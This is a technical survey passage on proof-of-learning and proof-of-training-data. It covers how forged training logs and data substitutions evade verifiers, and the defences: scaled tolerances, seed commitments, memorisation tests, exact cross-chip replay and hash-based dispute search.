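In that paper, Fang and colleagues set out the three assumptions behind the check and tested each one. The first, which they call reproducibility, is that the verifier can repeat any honest step with an error below one fixed δ. But the noise changes during training. Zhang's group had already noticed that honest errors are larger early on, before the model settles. A fixed δ has to exceed the largest honest error, so it is too loose for most of the run.

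A forger can exploit the tolerance δ with a log in which the weights barely move. If the logged update and the one the verifier computes are both much smaller than δ, so is the difference between them, and the verifier accepts the step. Fang's group built such logs for ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. They set the normalised tolerance at 0.008 and gave the verifier every advantage, including the time to re-run every update, but the forged logs still passed easily.

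The forgery also took far less computation than Zhang's. Fang's group measured computation in forward passes, each of which runs the model once on a batch. Computing the gradient takes about two more, so an honest training step counts as three. In the table, *n* is the number of rounds Zhang's method spends adjusting each batch of images, and *u* is the number of logged updates per epoch. The last column assumes *k* = 100, *n* = 10, *Q* = 1 and *u* = 3.9.

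| How the log was made | Forward passes per logged interval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 3*k* | 300 |
| Altered images (2021) | (43*n* + 1)*k* | 43,100 |
| Altered images, faster version (2021) | 43*n* + 1 | 431 |
| Near-zero updates (2022) | 1 | 1 |
| Large decoy updates (2022) | 3*kQ*/*u* + 1 | 78 |

By this count, Zhang's attacks take more computation per interval than honest training, and they save computation overall only because the forged log is much shorter. The near-zero forgery can list as many steps as the real run. It takes at most as much computation as one forward pass, because the forger does only about one arithmetic operation per weight.

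The repair is to scale the tolerance to the size of the update, as *SciCheck* also does. If *g* is the change in the weights according to the log and *g*′ is the change the verifier obtains, the verifier accepts the update only if

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \cdot \min\{\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert\}$$

Suppose α = 1. If the log records a move of 0.5 and the re-run moves the weights by 0.001, the difference is about 0.5. That might be well below a fixed δ, but it is about 500 times the scaled tolerance.

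The rule also limits the angle between the two updates to 60 degrees when α = 1 and about 6 degrees when α = 0.1. Direction matters because a re-run update pointing the opposite way would undo the training claimed in the log.

With α = 1, the rule rejected both the near-zero forgery and the attack with altered images. To test whether it would also reject honest provers who take small steps, Fang's group trained a model with a learning rate 100 times lower than usual. The model passed in all five runs. They reported that the rule stopped every attack known at the time. But it can't stop a forger who puts false updates where the verifier never checks, so the verifier also has to change which updates it checks.

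Nobody has proved that this tolerance is the best one. Fang and colleagues showed that each step has a smallest tolerance that accepts a chosen share of honest updates and a largest tolerance that keeps accepted forgeries below a chosen rate. If the smallest is above the largest, no tolerance meets both requirements. Finding either value requires a model of the noise from the prover's hardware and software, and nobody has one.

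### Checking only the largest updates

The verifier re-runs only the *Q* largest updates per epoch, which assumes that if any update in the log is false, at least one of the updates it checks is also false. Fang's group call this assumption representativeness.

They broke this assumption with the decoys that Jia's group had foreseen. In their test the verifier checked five updates per epoch, and the forged log contained five large, genuine ones. The verifier picked those five every time and accepted the log, though checking a sixth would have exposed the forgery. A larger *Q* also makes the forger do more computation. In the table's example, preparing for *Q* = 3 instead of 1 raises the work from 78 forward passes to 232, more than three quarters of the computation needed for honest training.

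Choosing a small set of updates that vouches for all the others remains an open problem. The size of an update is a poor guide, because it ignores how that update relates to the rest of the run. Random sampling avoids the problem by giving the forger nothing to predict. If a share *s* of the segments is false and the verifier draws *m* of them, the probability of catching at least one is at least

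$$1 - (1 - s)^m$$

The near-zero forgery is false throughout, so with a scaled tolerance one draw is enough to expose it.

*SciCheck* reports that this formula roughly matched its measurements on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The guarantee holds only if the draws stay hidden until the prover has committed to the whole run. If the verifier announces a fixed number of draws epoch by epoch, the prover can count them and fabricate the rest of the run after the last one. The re-runs took under 1.5 seconds per submission, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier first trains a reference model. That is acceptable for a small network but would be impractical for a frontier model.

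### A shortcut from the final weights

The remaining assumption is that knowing the final weights doesn't help anyone construct a valid log with less computation than training requires. The forgeries above don't refute it, because their logs contain updates that no honest training would produce. A forger would refute it by using less computation than training to construct a log in which every step is genuine.

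Fang's group first tested whether a forger could order the training examples so that an unrelated model would move towards the stolen one. They took one training step with each example in turn, and every step moved the model further away. This held for a new model and for one that had already been trained for 200 epochs on the stolen model's outputs.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a batch averages the updates from its examples. Suppose the stolen weights lie one unit east of the model's current weights. One example would move the model 0.1 east and 1 north, and another would move it 0.1 east and 1 south. Either alone would increase the distance to the stolen weights, but their average reduces it to 0.9.

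They then tried synthetic data, but moving the model towards the stolen weights usually made it worse at its task, and improving it at the task usually moved it away from those weights. The most promising attempt gave the forger control of the optimiser, which the original rules don't allow. The distance to the stolen weights then shrank steadily, but it was still well above zero after as much computation as honest training requires.

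None of the attacks tested broke the assumption that forging a record takes at least as much compute as training, but the assumption is unproven. A proof would have to settle whether knowing one good set of weights reveals a way to reach it with less compute, which is an open question in learning theory. The assumption offers no protection for simple models with a single best solution, such as ordinary linear regression, since anyone who trains on the same data ends up with the same weights.

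Fang and colleagues did derive some properties that a cheap forging method would need to have. If *E* is the average cost of an honest run, then the probability that an honest run costs less than a fraction *c* of it is at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{cost})}{(1-c)^2 E^2}$$

If the compute used by honest runs varies with a standard deviation of 5% of the average, at most 1% of those runs use less than half the average. A method that regularly produced valid logs with half the average compute would therefore be producing logs that honest training almost never produces. A verifier who knew what those logs looked like could screen for them, but so far nobody knows.

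### Commitments and dates

The original scheme's data signatures give some protection because they commit the prover to the training data. Fang and colleagues point out that a forger then has to prepare data for the entire log in advance, not only for the steps the verifier checks. Attacks with altered images therefore take more work, but this requirement does little against the near-zero forgery, in which the data can be arbitrary.

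They also require the original scheme's timestamp, which gives the owner priority over anyone who later forges a log ending in the same weights. But the timestamp protects only an owner who registered the log before the theft. If an insider leaks the weights before the owner registers, the thief's log may have the earlier date.

### Programs that conceal their target

Jia's group assumed that the verifier could read the training settings and would notice a penalty that pulls the model towards weights the prover shouldn't have yet. Chang and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, the prover submits the training algorithm as an executable program, because rebuilding every algorithm from a description would be too much work for the verifier. A program with a hidden pull towards the stolen weights then passes any re-run check, including one with a scaled tolerance, because the verifier's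 copy applies the same pull.

They sort forgeries by whether the forger falsifies the training program or the data, and by whether the forger produces the checkpoints by running that program or makes them up first. They assume the thief has the final weights, the training data and even the random seed. They also assume that no program can reach the stolen weights with less computation than honest training unless it uses those weights as a target. This is close to the earlier assumption about how much computation forgery takes, so their security argument has the same gap.

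The argument uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In honest training, the data determines how the weights change at each step, so the checkpoints contain a lot of information about the data. If a program instead moves the weights towards a fixed target regardless of the data, the checkpoints contain less. Chang and colleagues prove this for the program-based forgeries they model, and argue that logs with fabricated data can be detected in a similar way.

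Nobody can measure mutual information directly for models with hundreds of thousands of weights, so the test uses a substitute. The verifier constructs a small set of synthetic images that would move a model along the logged path, trains new models on those images, and tests the models' accuracy on real data. Images constructed from a genuine log should produce more accurate models. The verifier needs some test data but never sees the prover's training data.

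To evaluate the test, Chang's group used four attacks to forge seven logs and compared each with an honest log. They divided the accuracy from the honest log by the accuracy from the forged one, so a ratio above 1 means the verifier picks the right prover. The table shows the ratio for the most successful forgery in each setting. A dash means they didn't report a result.

| Model and dataset | 10 synthetic images | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
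|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| Small network, CIFAR-100 | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

With too few synthetic images, a forged log often beat the honest one, but with the largest sets the honest log always won. On CIFAR-100 its margin grew with model size, while on CIFAR-10 its margin was widest for the small network. The hidden pull was usually the hardest forgery to detect. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the near-zero forgery lost to the honest log by a factor of 2.75, but the hidden pull came within 7%, a margin that is averaged over three newly trained models and is weak evidence for a court.

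A more basic problem is that the verifier picks the best of several logs. If the real owner kept no log and two thieves each submit a forgery, the verifier will accept one of the forgeries. A court would need an absolute standard with known error rates, so that it could reject every claimant. Chang's group also acknowledge that most methods for making the synthetic data were designed for images, and that the test could require a great deal of computation for large language models because of their size.

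They also attacked a 2023 scheme by Yunpeng Liu and colleagues that checks a log using six statistics of its checkpoints, without re-running any training. A forged log matched the honest one on five of them. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, should be smaller in an honest run, but it was 0.021 in the honest log and 0.019 in the forged one. The attack gave the thief much more data than Liu's group had allowed for, and saved checkpoints only every five epochs. But *SciCheck* later found the same weakness independently. None of the statistical detectors it tried rated fabricated runs that replayed genuine gradient statistics as more anomalous than honest runs.

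### Adding a watermark

Another approach requires a second kind of evidence from the prover. *Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Learning Against Spoofing Attacks Using Feature-Based Model Watermarking* (Ural and Yoshigoe, 2024) has the prover embed a watermark in the model's features or weights during training and record it alongside the log. *SecurePoL* (Ural and Yoshigoe, 2025) extends the idea to three kinds of watermark: responses to trigger inputs, small changes to a few weights, and an extra output branch that leaves the main model unchanged. The verifier accepts a claim only if the training log and the watermark are consistent with each other.

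Combining proof-of-learning with a watermark helps against a thief who has the weights but doesn't know the owner's secret triggers. It helps less against one who briefly fine-tunes the stolen model to add a new watermark and then forges a log that ends in the result. The owner's watermark may survive that fine-tuning and provide useful evidence, but that evidence would come mostly from the watermark, not the training log. The combination also loses one advantage of proof-of-learning, which was that developers didn't have to change how they trained.

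*PoLO* (2025) relies even more heavily on watermarks, replacing gradient-based proofs with a chain of watermarks linked by cryptographic hashes. It reduces the computation needed for verification to 1.5% to 10% of that needed for training. Forging a proof took 1.1 to 4 times as much effort as making one honestly. At the low end, a 10% more efficient forging method would eliminate the difference.

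### Checks that begin before training ends

Several schemes from 2026 leave the prover fewer choices. *OVIG* is for a model owner who hires someone else to train an existing model further. Before the work begins, the owner publishes the starting weights, data, batch schedule, optimiser, replay interval and a tolerance set for that interval. This stops a forger from choosing a long interval, as was possible in Zhang's experiments. The scheme doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's internal state, which gave Fang's group their most promising route to the stolen weights.

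In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe software that fingerprints the weights and the optimiser's state before and after every update, and adds the fingerprints to a signed chain. The fingerprints taken after one update must match those taken before the next. The software also replays randomly chosen updates during training, so the developer doesn't have to store thousands of checkpoints in case of a dispute. If it replayed 1% of updates, it would miss all of 300 false updates about 5% of the time, but it would miss a single false update 99% of the time.

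Liu and Sharma tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, far larger than the networks in the earlier experiments. On the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. But the fast version runs its checks in a disguised program on the developer's own machine. Its security depends on the developer being unable to copy, alter or imitate that program, which is a strong assumption when the developer controls the machine.

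### A checklist for the verifier

1. Set the checkpointing interval, or require one that a published standard fixed before training began. Don't loosen the tolerance for a prover who chose a longer interval.
2. Check that the prover committed to the data, checkpoints, optimiser states and settings before the dispute arose. Find out whether anyone else had the weights before that date.
3. Demand the training program as source code, and read it. Look for any use of the final weights, and ask for an explanation if the learning rate is far outside the normal range.
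4. Compare the number of steps in the log with what similar models need.
5. Re-run the largest updates in each epoch and a random sample of the rest, drawn only after the prover has committed to the whole log. Decide how small a forged share would matter, and use that to set the number of draws.
6. Scale the tolerance to the size of each update. Calibrate it on honest runs, using different machines for the training and the re-run.
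7. Confirm that the optimiser's state at the end of each re-run segment agrees with the logged state at the start of the next.
8. Hold rival logs to the same fixed standard, and reject all of them if none meets it.
9. Treat watermarks, accuracy curves and gradient statistics as supporting evidence, and don't accept them in place of a re-run.

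## Proving which data was used, and that other data was not

A regulator may want to know whether a developer trained a model on code for cyberattacks, and a novelist may want to know whether the developer used her book. Evidence that the developer trained the model answers neither question. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced proof-of-training-data to answer such questions. The prover gives the verifier a transcript containing the dataset, code, settings and checkpoints. With high probability, the verifier must accept an honest transcript and reject any transcript that names a dataset other than the one used.

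Proving what data a model was trained on is harder than proof-of-learning, which only has to stop forgers who want to do less computation than honest training takes. A developer hiding its use of a pirated library might be willing to do more, so a proof-of-training-data has to withstand any computationally feasible forgery. A protocol that did this would also work as a proof-of-learning, because the size of the dataset indicates how much computation the training took.

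Nobody can prove that a practical protocol meets this standard, so Choi and colleagues test theirs against a list of attacks. They concede that a check that uses a practical amount of computing power will almost certainly miss a transcript that is false about only a few examples. Re-running everything is unrealistic because a government would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

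### Fixing the seed and the data order

Many forgeries depend on the forger's freedom to pick convenient starting weights, or to craft data for the weights the model has at that moment. Choi and colleagues remove this freedom by deriving the random seed from the dataset itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples, *H* is a cryptographic hash, ∘ joins strings end to end, and *r* is a random number that the prover chooses. Publicly known generators turn the seed *s* into the starting weights and the data order. The prover holds the last examples in that order out of training for later tests.

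To craft an image that pushes the model in a chosen direction, someone has to know the weights at the training step that uses the image. Those weights depend on the seed, which depends on the image, so changing one pixel changes the whole run.

The number *r* lets a developer run several experiments on the same data. It has 32 bits, so each dataset has about 4.3 billion possible seeds. A thief could search these for starting weights that lead to a stolen model, but this should be infeasible for a deep network, because training can end at a vast number of different sets of weights. Choi and colleagues argue this informally, and their argument doesn't cover linear models.

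In a toy version, four records, A to D, contain the numbers 12, 25, 31 and 48. A number's fingerprint is the remainder when its square is divided by 101, so the records' fingerprints are 43, 19, 52 and 82. The developer chooses *r* = 10, appends it to the fingerprints to get 4319528210, and fingerprints that number to get a seed of 16. If we number the 24 possible orders of the records alphabetically from 0, number 16 is C, D, A, B.

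- **Day one.** The developer publishes the seed, 16, with a date. The scheme works without publication, but the date stops the developer from choosing a dataset after a dispute begins. A cautious developer would publish a fingerprint of the seed instead, because anyone who has the seed can generate the starting weights.
- **The check.** The developer reveals the four fingerprints and *r*. The verifier recomputes the seed, regenerates the starting weights and the order, and asks to see whichever records they want to test.
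- **What the developer can't change.** Suppose C is a pirated novel, and the developer would now like to show the number 32 in its place. The fingerprint of 32 is 14, which changes the seed to 45 and the order to D, B, C, A (45 leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 24). The published seed no longer matches, and neither do the checkpoints. The developer is equally stuck with *r*, the starting weights and the held-out set.

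The toy fingerprint is easy to cheat because 70 and 31 have the same fingerprint. With a real hash, nobody can feasibly find such a pair.

The seed fixes the list of records to train on, but the developer can still train on a record that isn't on the list or skip one that is. The verifier needs other tests to find out whether the developer followed the list.

### A test based on temporary memorisation

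A language model does slightly better on text it has just seen than on similar text it hasn't. Choi and colleagues measure this by taking the model's average loss on the held-out set and subtracting its loss on one training example:

$$M(d, W) = \text{average held-out loss at } W - L(d, W)$$

Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.2 both before and after a segment of training, while the loss on one example in the segment falls from 3.2 to 3.0. Memorisation of that example has risen from 0 to 0.2. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, average memorisation of a segment's data peaked at the checkpoint right after the segment, then faded.

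To check the data order, the verifier samples examples from a segment and counts how many have a larger rise than the median for the whole training set. If the claimed order is false, about half will. If 60 out of 100 do, the p-value is about 0.03. The verifier can strengthen the result by combining many checkpoints.

A second version of the test looks for skipped data. The verifier finds the range containing the lowest tenth of the rises among held-out examples, then measures what share of the segment's examples fall in it. Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should fall in this range. If the developer skipped half the segment, at least 5% of its examples should fall there. If the verifier finds only 2%, the developer skipped at most about a fifth. The printed formula has its inequality reversed, so it selects the highest tenth instead.

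The tests take little computation because they only require computing losses. The verifier samples 1% of each segment and computes the equivalent of four losses per sampled example. Each loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or 1.3% of the original training computation. This excludes re-running segments, each of which would add another 5.6% in a run with 18 segments.

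### Which false transcripts the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 18,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, because the developer, EleutherAI, had released the exact order of their training data. The table gives the results for GPT-2.

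| Forgery | What the forger does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins two separate runs after the ninth checkpoint | The weights jump, and memorisation of earlier data cuts off |
| Interpolation | Bridges the gap with weighted averages of two checkpoints | Held-out loss looks normal, but the memorisation test exposes it |
| Subtraction | Skips 5%, 50% or 95% of the data | The memorisation test flags it |
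| Addition | Adds 50% more web text, or 5% computer code, to one segment | The memorisation test misses it; an unusually large weight change flags the segment, and re-running it confirms the forgery |

The subtraction test was unreliable on the smallest Pythia model but worked on the two larger ones. Memorisation also weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low, but it stayed clear in the model with 1 billion weights. These results are encouraging for using the test on large models.

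Undisclosed additions to the training data matter most to a rights holder, because a developer with something to hide would make them. The verifier can't test for memorisation of examples they don't know about, so they have to rely on re-running segments of the training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this would miss a modest addition to a few segments. They conclude that the protocol can't yet detect copyright violations, or the small amount of data needed to plant a backdoor (a secret input that triggers a chosen behaviour). It may also miss tiny direct edits to the weights, and a forger might hide a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than the one reported.

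The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where much of the training data is created only as the model acts, so nobody can commit to it in advance. This is a large gap because reinforcement learning is now a major part of training leading models.

### Rewriting a log to leave out one record

Some claims are only about which data was not used. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, recommended proof-of-learning as a way to verify that a developer had used no other dataset. But members of the group that invented proof-of-learning had already argued that a training log can't be used to prove this. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) considered a developer who has to remove someone's data under privacy law. Instead of retraining the model without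 that data, a dishonest developer could keep the model and forge the log, a technique called data forging, by replacing the person's data with other records that produce nearly the same updates.

This is much easier than forging a log for a stolen model, because a thief has only the final weights and must invent a sequence of training steps that leads to them. The developer already has the genuine log and only needs to alter the steps that used the record, which is 20 steps in a run of 20 epochs.

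In the one-weight model used earlier, with *w* = 1, the example *x* = 2 with correct answer 6 has a gradient of −16 and moves *w* to 1.8. The example *x* = 1 with correct answer 9 also has a gradient of −16, so the developer could list it in the log instead, and a re-run would match exactly. This swap works only at *w* = 1. At *w* = 1.8 the gradients are −9.6 and −14.4, so the developer needs a new substitute each time the original example comes up in training.

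In a real network, the substitute has to match the update to every weight. Large batches make this easier because each update is an average over the batch. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ², the average over *b* examples has variance σ²/*b*, so two large batches from the same source tend to produce similar updates. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, the probability that one dataset can substitute for another approaches 1 as *b* grows without limit, but the theorem has little bearing on the batch sizes developers actually use.

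They therefore tried it on LeNet5, using MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. For each affected step, they drew random batches that excluded the record and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. The error was below 10<sup>−4</sup>, and about 10<sup>−6</sup> with batches of 1,000. It stayed below 10<sup>−4</sup> even when they drew substitutes from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. They concluded that a sequence of checkpoints can't prove that a record wasn't used, and that the verifier has to audit the procedure the developer ran.

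### Denying that a record was used

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, turned data forging into a legal defence. If someone uses membership inference to argue that a particular record was in the training set, the model's owner can reply with a proof of repudiation, evidence that they could feasibly have obtained the same model from a dataset without that record. In practice, the proof is a rewritten training log that leads to almost the same weights. Kong and colleagues reduced the computation about a thousandfold by reusing substitute batches for many records.

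Kong and colleagues produced valid repudiations for at least 98.8% of the records in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. A repudiation counted as valid if the rewritten log led to nearly the same weights and membership tests gave the same answers for both models. They didn't establish whether a careful verifier could tell the swaps from hardware noise.

The method fails for unusual records. In the simplest case they analyse, a linear classifier is trained on one example at a time, and the disputed record lies outside a plane that contains all the others. Training on any substitute then moves the weights in a direction within that plane, so it can't match the original update. ModelBest's scans of the Bamboo Slips might be hard to repudiate because little else looks like them.

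Even where it works, a proof of repudiation is a weak defence. Developers can produce one whether or not they used the record, so it doesn't make either account more likely. It also doesn't change the membership test's false positive rate. It harms honest developers, who can no longer clear themselves with an ordinary log if the verifier accepts a loose tolerance.

### The tolerance at which a swap shows

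Two groups replied that the swaps are not good enough. Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, asked whether two different batches can produce exactly the same update. They derived conditions that a verifier can check at a given checkpoint and proved that the step is unforgeable if the conditions hold. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including some the earlier method had classed as forgeable. Baluta's thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), lists 55 such checkpoints from three small image classifiers.

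Baluta has presented this test as a way for courts to settle disputes over copyrighted training data beyond reasonable doubt. That requires a verifier to reproduce the training run exactly, which hardware noise normally prevents. In the thesis, rounding differences of 10<sup>−14</sup> caused models to diverge within five epochs.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the errors from honest re-runs and from forgeries in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They trained four small models, with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, and re-ran single training steps. With ordinary 32-bit numbers on the same hardware, honest errors never exceeded about 10<sup>−6</sup>. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest ones.

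Replacing one example was easier, but the results varied widely. In 32-bit training, the errors ranged from about ten times the honest level to nearly 100,000 times. Replacement worked best when the model already fit the example well, because such an example barely affects the update. Early in training, the model fits almost no examples well, and the forger has to replace the example in those epochs too.

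The next table combines these measurements with those of Thudi and colleagues for LeNet5 on MNIST.

| Tolerance for one step | Honest log | Log with a record swapped out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Passes only with the same hardware and software, in deterministic mode | Fails |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | Passes on the same type of graphics processor, fails on a different one | Fails |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | Passes on both types tested | The best swaps are borderline |
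| 10<sup>−4</sup> | Passes, even with 16-bit numbers on the same hardware | Can pass |

A tolerance of 10<sup>−7</sup> or below favours the verifier, and one of 10<sup>−4</sup> favours the forger. In between, the result depends on the record and the batch size. The verifier also has to know what hardware the developer used. Deterministic mode removed the error on identical processors, but raised it from 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> when the processors differed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports exact replication across three types of processor, which would make zero tolerance practical.

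Low-precision training makes forgery harder to detect. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training large models, errors from honest training reached 6 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. Swapping one example in a batch of 100 sometimes produced an error no larger than those.

The tolerances proposed for proof-of-learning are far too loose for this purpose. Jia and colleagues suggested about 0.7 for ResNet-20, although that was for a larger model and several steps at a time. Making the tolerance proportional to the size of the update, which stopped the near-zero forgery, doesn't help either. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 examples whose gradients all have the same length. Swapping one example changes the average gradient by at most 2/1,000 of that length. Even if the gradients point in random directions and mostly cancel, the average is about 1/32 of that length, so the swap changes it by no more than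 about 6%. A verifier who allows a 10% difference would accept the swap.

The errors Jia and colleagues measured for single honest training steps were roughly 70,000 times the largest that Suliman and colleagues found in 32-bit training. Different models and settings probably explain some of the gap, but the gap adds to the suspicion that unrecorded crops and flips inflated Jia and colleagues' figures.

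A forger could also construct new examples instead of searching for existing ones. Suliman and colleagues proved that for some networks, infinitely many different batches give exactly the same gradient, and they built image batches whose gradients matched to within about 10<sup>−7</sup>, a difference small enough to pass for hardware noise. But the method doesn't guarantee that pixel values stay within the range of a real image, and they conjecture that finding valid images may be computationally infeasible. A verifier should therefore check that every example is a valid input. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a cryptographic scheme for proving that a developer has removed data, also allows for substitute batches of a different size from the original, which gives the forger more options. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) develops a theory of the limits of forging, and its results agree with the experiments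 in which forgeries were detectable.

### What a claim of absence requires

A seed commitment exposes the rewritten log if the record was on the original list, because removing the record changes the starting weights and the order of the other records. A developer can avoid this by leaving the record off the original list and training on it anyway. The only trace is then a small error in the steps that used the record.

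To find that error, the verifier has to re-run those steps at a strict tolerance without knowing which ones to check. In a run that goes through the data once, a record affects only one step, which a random sample will probably miss. Suliman and colleagues conclude that proving what data a model was trained on requires re-running every step, which may be impossible for large language models. A large hidden dataset is much easier to find because it affects many steps.

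Liu and Sharma designed their training witness partly to support claims that a developer did not use certain data, a kind of claim most statistical tests can't support. But the witness also relies on sampling, so it provides only weak evidence about a single record.

Cryptographic proofs could avoid the need for sampling. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can later request the result of any calculation on the committed data, with a proof that it is correct. For instance, the auditor could learn how many documents contain a passage from a disputed novel without seeing the documents. This is the most direct way to support a claim that data was not used, but the survey describes zero-knowledge proofs of training as still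 at the prototype stage.

*ZKPROV* (2025) proves that a language model was trained on a dataset from an approved source without proving the training computation itself, which avoids much of the work. That could satisfy a hospital that wants assurance about where a model's medical data came from. It is less useful to a novelist who wants proof that their books weren't used, because it doesn't show that the model was trained only on the approved data.

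All of these methods take the committed data as given, and its labels may be wrong. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which ties zero-knowledge proofs of training to records of where the data came from, points to widely used datasets whose licensing information is missing or ambiguous. A verifier also can't rely on hashes to find a disputed work, because changing one comma produces a completely different hash. They have to search the text itself for the work, including quotations, translations and reformatted copies of it.

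## Exact replay, cryptographic proof and secure hardware

A verifier who re-runs part of a logged training run has to accept small differences from the logged results, and most of the forgeries described so far exploit that tolerance. A prover can make the tolerance unnecessary by making the arithmetic repeat exactly on other machines, by proving cryptographically that each step followed the training procedure, or by training on a chip that signs a record of the program it ran. The prover has to choose before training starts. The options differ in how much they burden the prover and in whom the verifier has to trust.

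### Making different chips agree

Different kinds of chip can produce different results even when the software runs in deterministic mode, partly because they add long sums in different orders. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) list several other reasons in *OPEN-1B*. To compute *a* × *b* + *c*, some chips round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0.0001 with one rounding and 0 with two. Apple's graphics processors replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed also produces different numbers on different makes of chip.

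A verifier who owns the same type of chip as the prover avoids most of this. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that deterministic operations slowed the training of a Llama model with 7 billion weights by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight Nvidia H100s. Determinism is a much greater burden when several chips share the work of each layer, a common way of splitting a large model, because it cuts the bandwidth between chips by 64% to 89%.

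In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh made training runs match across different Nvidia chips. Their trainer computes each layer with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits. Differences between chips start in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when a value lies close to the midpoint between two rounded values. For example, if one chip gets 1.2349 and another gets 1.2351, rounding to three significant digits gives 1.23 on the first and 1.24 on the second, and the two runs then diverge.

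The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded each value near a midpoint up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way. The trainer must leave values far from a midpoint out of the log. If the trainer got 1.2301 and the auditor got 1.2299, both would round to 1.23 without the log, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 1.22.

This produced identical weights for a full training run of ResNet-50 and for fine-tuning GPT-2, with every pairing of three chip types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. One ResNet-50 step produces about 456 million log entries, of which the auditor needs only about 25. Even compressed, the entries take more than 90 MB, roughly the size of the model's weights, so the prover could save a checkpoint at every step using about the same storage. The log for GPT-2 is smaller, at about 20 MB per step.

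The company Gensyn uses a more direct method in its software library RepOps, which fixes the order of the additions on every chip. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a separate sum, so a chip can still compute many entries at once as long as it adds up each one in the fixed order. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Verde* that training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer this way on an A100 chip and 374% longer on the smaller T4. They argue that fixing the order is safer than logging rounding decisions, which works only if the errors never spread beyond the extra digits.

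It may also be possible to keep the fast software and copy its arithmetic. Yang and Deng (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, treated Nvidia's closed-source matrix library as a black box, worked out the order of its operations, and rebuilt it to match its results bit for bit. They also wrote a checker that decides whether two compiled GPU programs will give identical results.

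Once an honest re-run matches exactly, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero. The near-zero forgery and the altered images then fail at any step the verifier re-runs, but a training program that secretly pulls the model's weights towards stolen ones still passes.

Exact replay also reduces storage, because a 32-byte hash can stand for each checkpoint. Jia and colleagues had rejected hashes because a re-run never matched the log. For the 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run, the hashes take up 2.5 MB, compared with 84 GB for the full checkpoints. The prover still has to keep a few full checkpoints to regenerate the others.

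### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Exact replay also makes it possible to settle a dispute about a long training run with little computation. Suppose a trainer and an auditor start from the same weights, each run 78,000 steps, and end with different weights. Each has already committed to a full list of checkpoint hashes using a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash fixes the whole list.

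The two parties first compare their hashes for step 39,000. If the hashes match, they search the second half of the run; if not, they search the first. Each comparison halves the disputed stretch, so narrowing 78,000 steps to one takes up to 17 comparisons. They end at a step where they agree on the weights before it but not after it, and a judge re-runs that step to find out who was wrong. This would be useless with ordinary training, because two honest runs on different chips produce different weights almost from the first step.

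Verde adapts the search to a client with little computing power. The client gives the same job to two or more providers and acts as referee if their results differ. The providers save 20 checkpoints each, find the first one on which they disagree, and re-run only the section before it, saving 20 more. Four rounds are enough for 78,000 steps. The providers repeat about 5% of the training in total, since 1/20 + 1/400 + … comes to 1/19.

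The providers compare hashes for each operation (such as one matrix multiplication) in the disputed step, and the referee recomputes only the first operation whose hashes differ. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

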